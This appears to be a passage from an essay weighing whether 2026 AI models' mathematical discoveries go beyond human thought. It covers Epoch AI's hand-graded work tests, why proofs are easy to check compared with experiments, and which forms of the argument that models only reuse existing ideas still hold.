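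In November Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that no model met that standard on any task, though GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. Howard would predict the reuse of ideas. Relying on first attempts is a different weakness, since a model may give up on a search that it could have continued.

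In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, the astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026) argues that the gap exists because mathematics, like chess, has formal rules that suit it to machines, while the other sciences depend on experiments whose outcomes AI can't anticipate. His claim about experiments is too strong, since the models in *Science Prediction Universe* ranked the outcomes of unpublished experiments better than chance. Formal rules also don't make proofs easy to find, since mathematicians already knew the rules behind every step of the unit distance proof but had not found the proof.

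Formal rules do make right answers easy to recognise, and that may explain more of the gap. If only one of 1,000 ideas is good, a test that is right 95% of the time will probably pass it, but will also pass about 50 bad ones, so an idea that passes has only a 2% chance of being good. A proof checker passes almost no bad proofs, so a model can make a thousand attempts and keep the one that works. This is also why OpenAI's success rate of 9% was such a good result. A laboratory that received 4,000 research proposals, 9% of them sound and the rest only plausible, would have to run experiments to find out which were sound.

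Much of the difficulty in mathematics also comes before a problem has been stated precisely. Epoch AI writes of its own mathematical benchmark, in *About FrontierMath*, that finding a concrete construction for a well-defined question is an important part of research, but only a part. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes one of his best theorems as shockingly easy to prove once the preliminaries are right. Working through a checklist of problems that people have designated as major is only one model of progress for Kasirzadeh (2026), who contrasts it in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* with a model in which progress has no fixed end. A conjecture that has stood for 80 years already reflects a great deal of human judgement about what is worth asking.

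Gowers guesses that AI will soon also be good at building theories and asking interesting questions. The 2026 discoveries offer little evidence either way, because people had come up with the problems that OpenAI and others gave their models.

### Which versions of the hull argument survive?

If "beyond human thought" means that nobody has had the idea yet, the strong argument's conclusion is false, so its premises can't all be true of the same space. The discoveries don't show which premise fails, because that depends on the embedding.

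Whether models have exceeded the human cognitive envelope depends on whether the comparison includes a time limit. No mathematician could settle hundreds of open problems across so many fields at about three hours each, so with a time limit the models are far ahead. If exceeding the envelope means having an idea that no person could ever have, the results do not show that models have done so. Wood thinks that people would have found the unit distance counterexample, and Alon and colleagues have since simplified the proof, so it is clearly within human reach. It is hard to see how anyone could show that a given theorem was permanently beyond human reach.

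The discoveries also don't refute a narrower version of the objection, which applies only to base models. The systems behind these discoveries probably had a great deal of further training, so their success doesn't show that imitation alone would have been enough.

The weaker argument, that reliability falls with distance from the training data, is consistent with all of the 2026 results. The success rate was 9%, and the many failures could have been on the problems furthest from existing work. OpenAI has not published the failures along with the successes, so outsiders cannot check whether they were.

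Vishal Misra's claim that models can navigate a known structure but can't create a new one is harder to judge. Most of the documented cases fit his claim, since the model connected areas that people had already studied, and the results don't test whether a model could produce a conceptual revolution like relativity. The code in the Unique Games proof fits his claim least. Moshkovitz calls it "alien craziness" and expects mathematicians to have a lot to learn from it.
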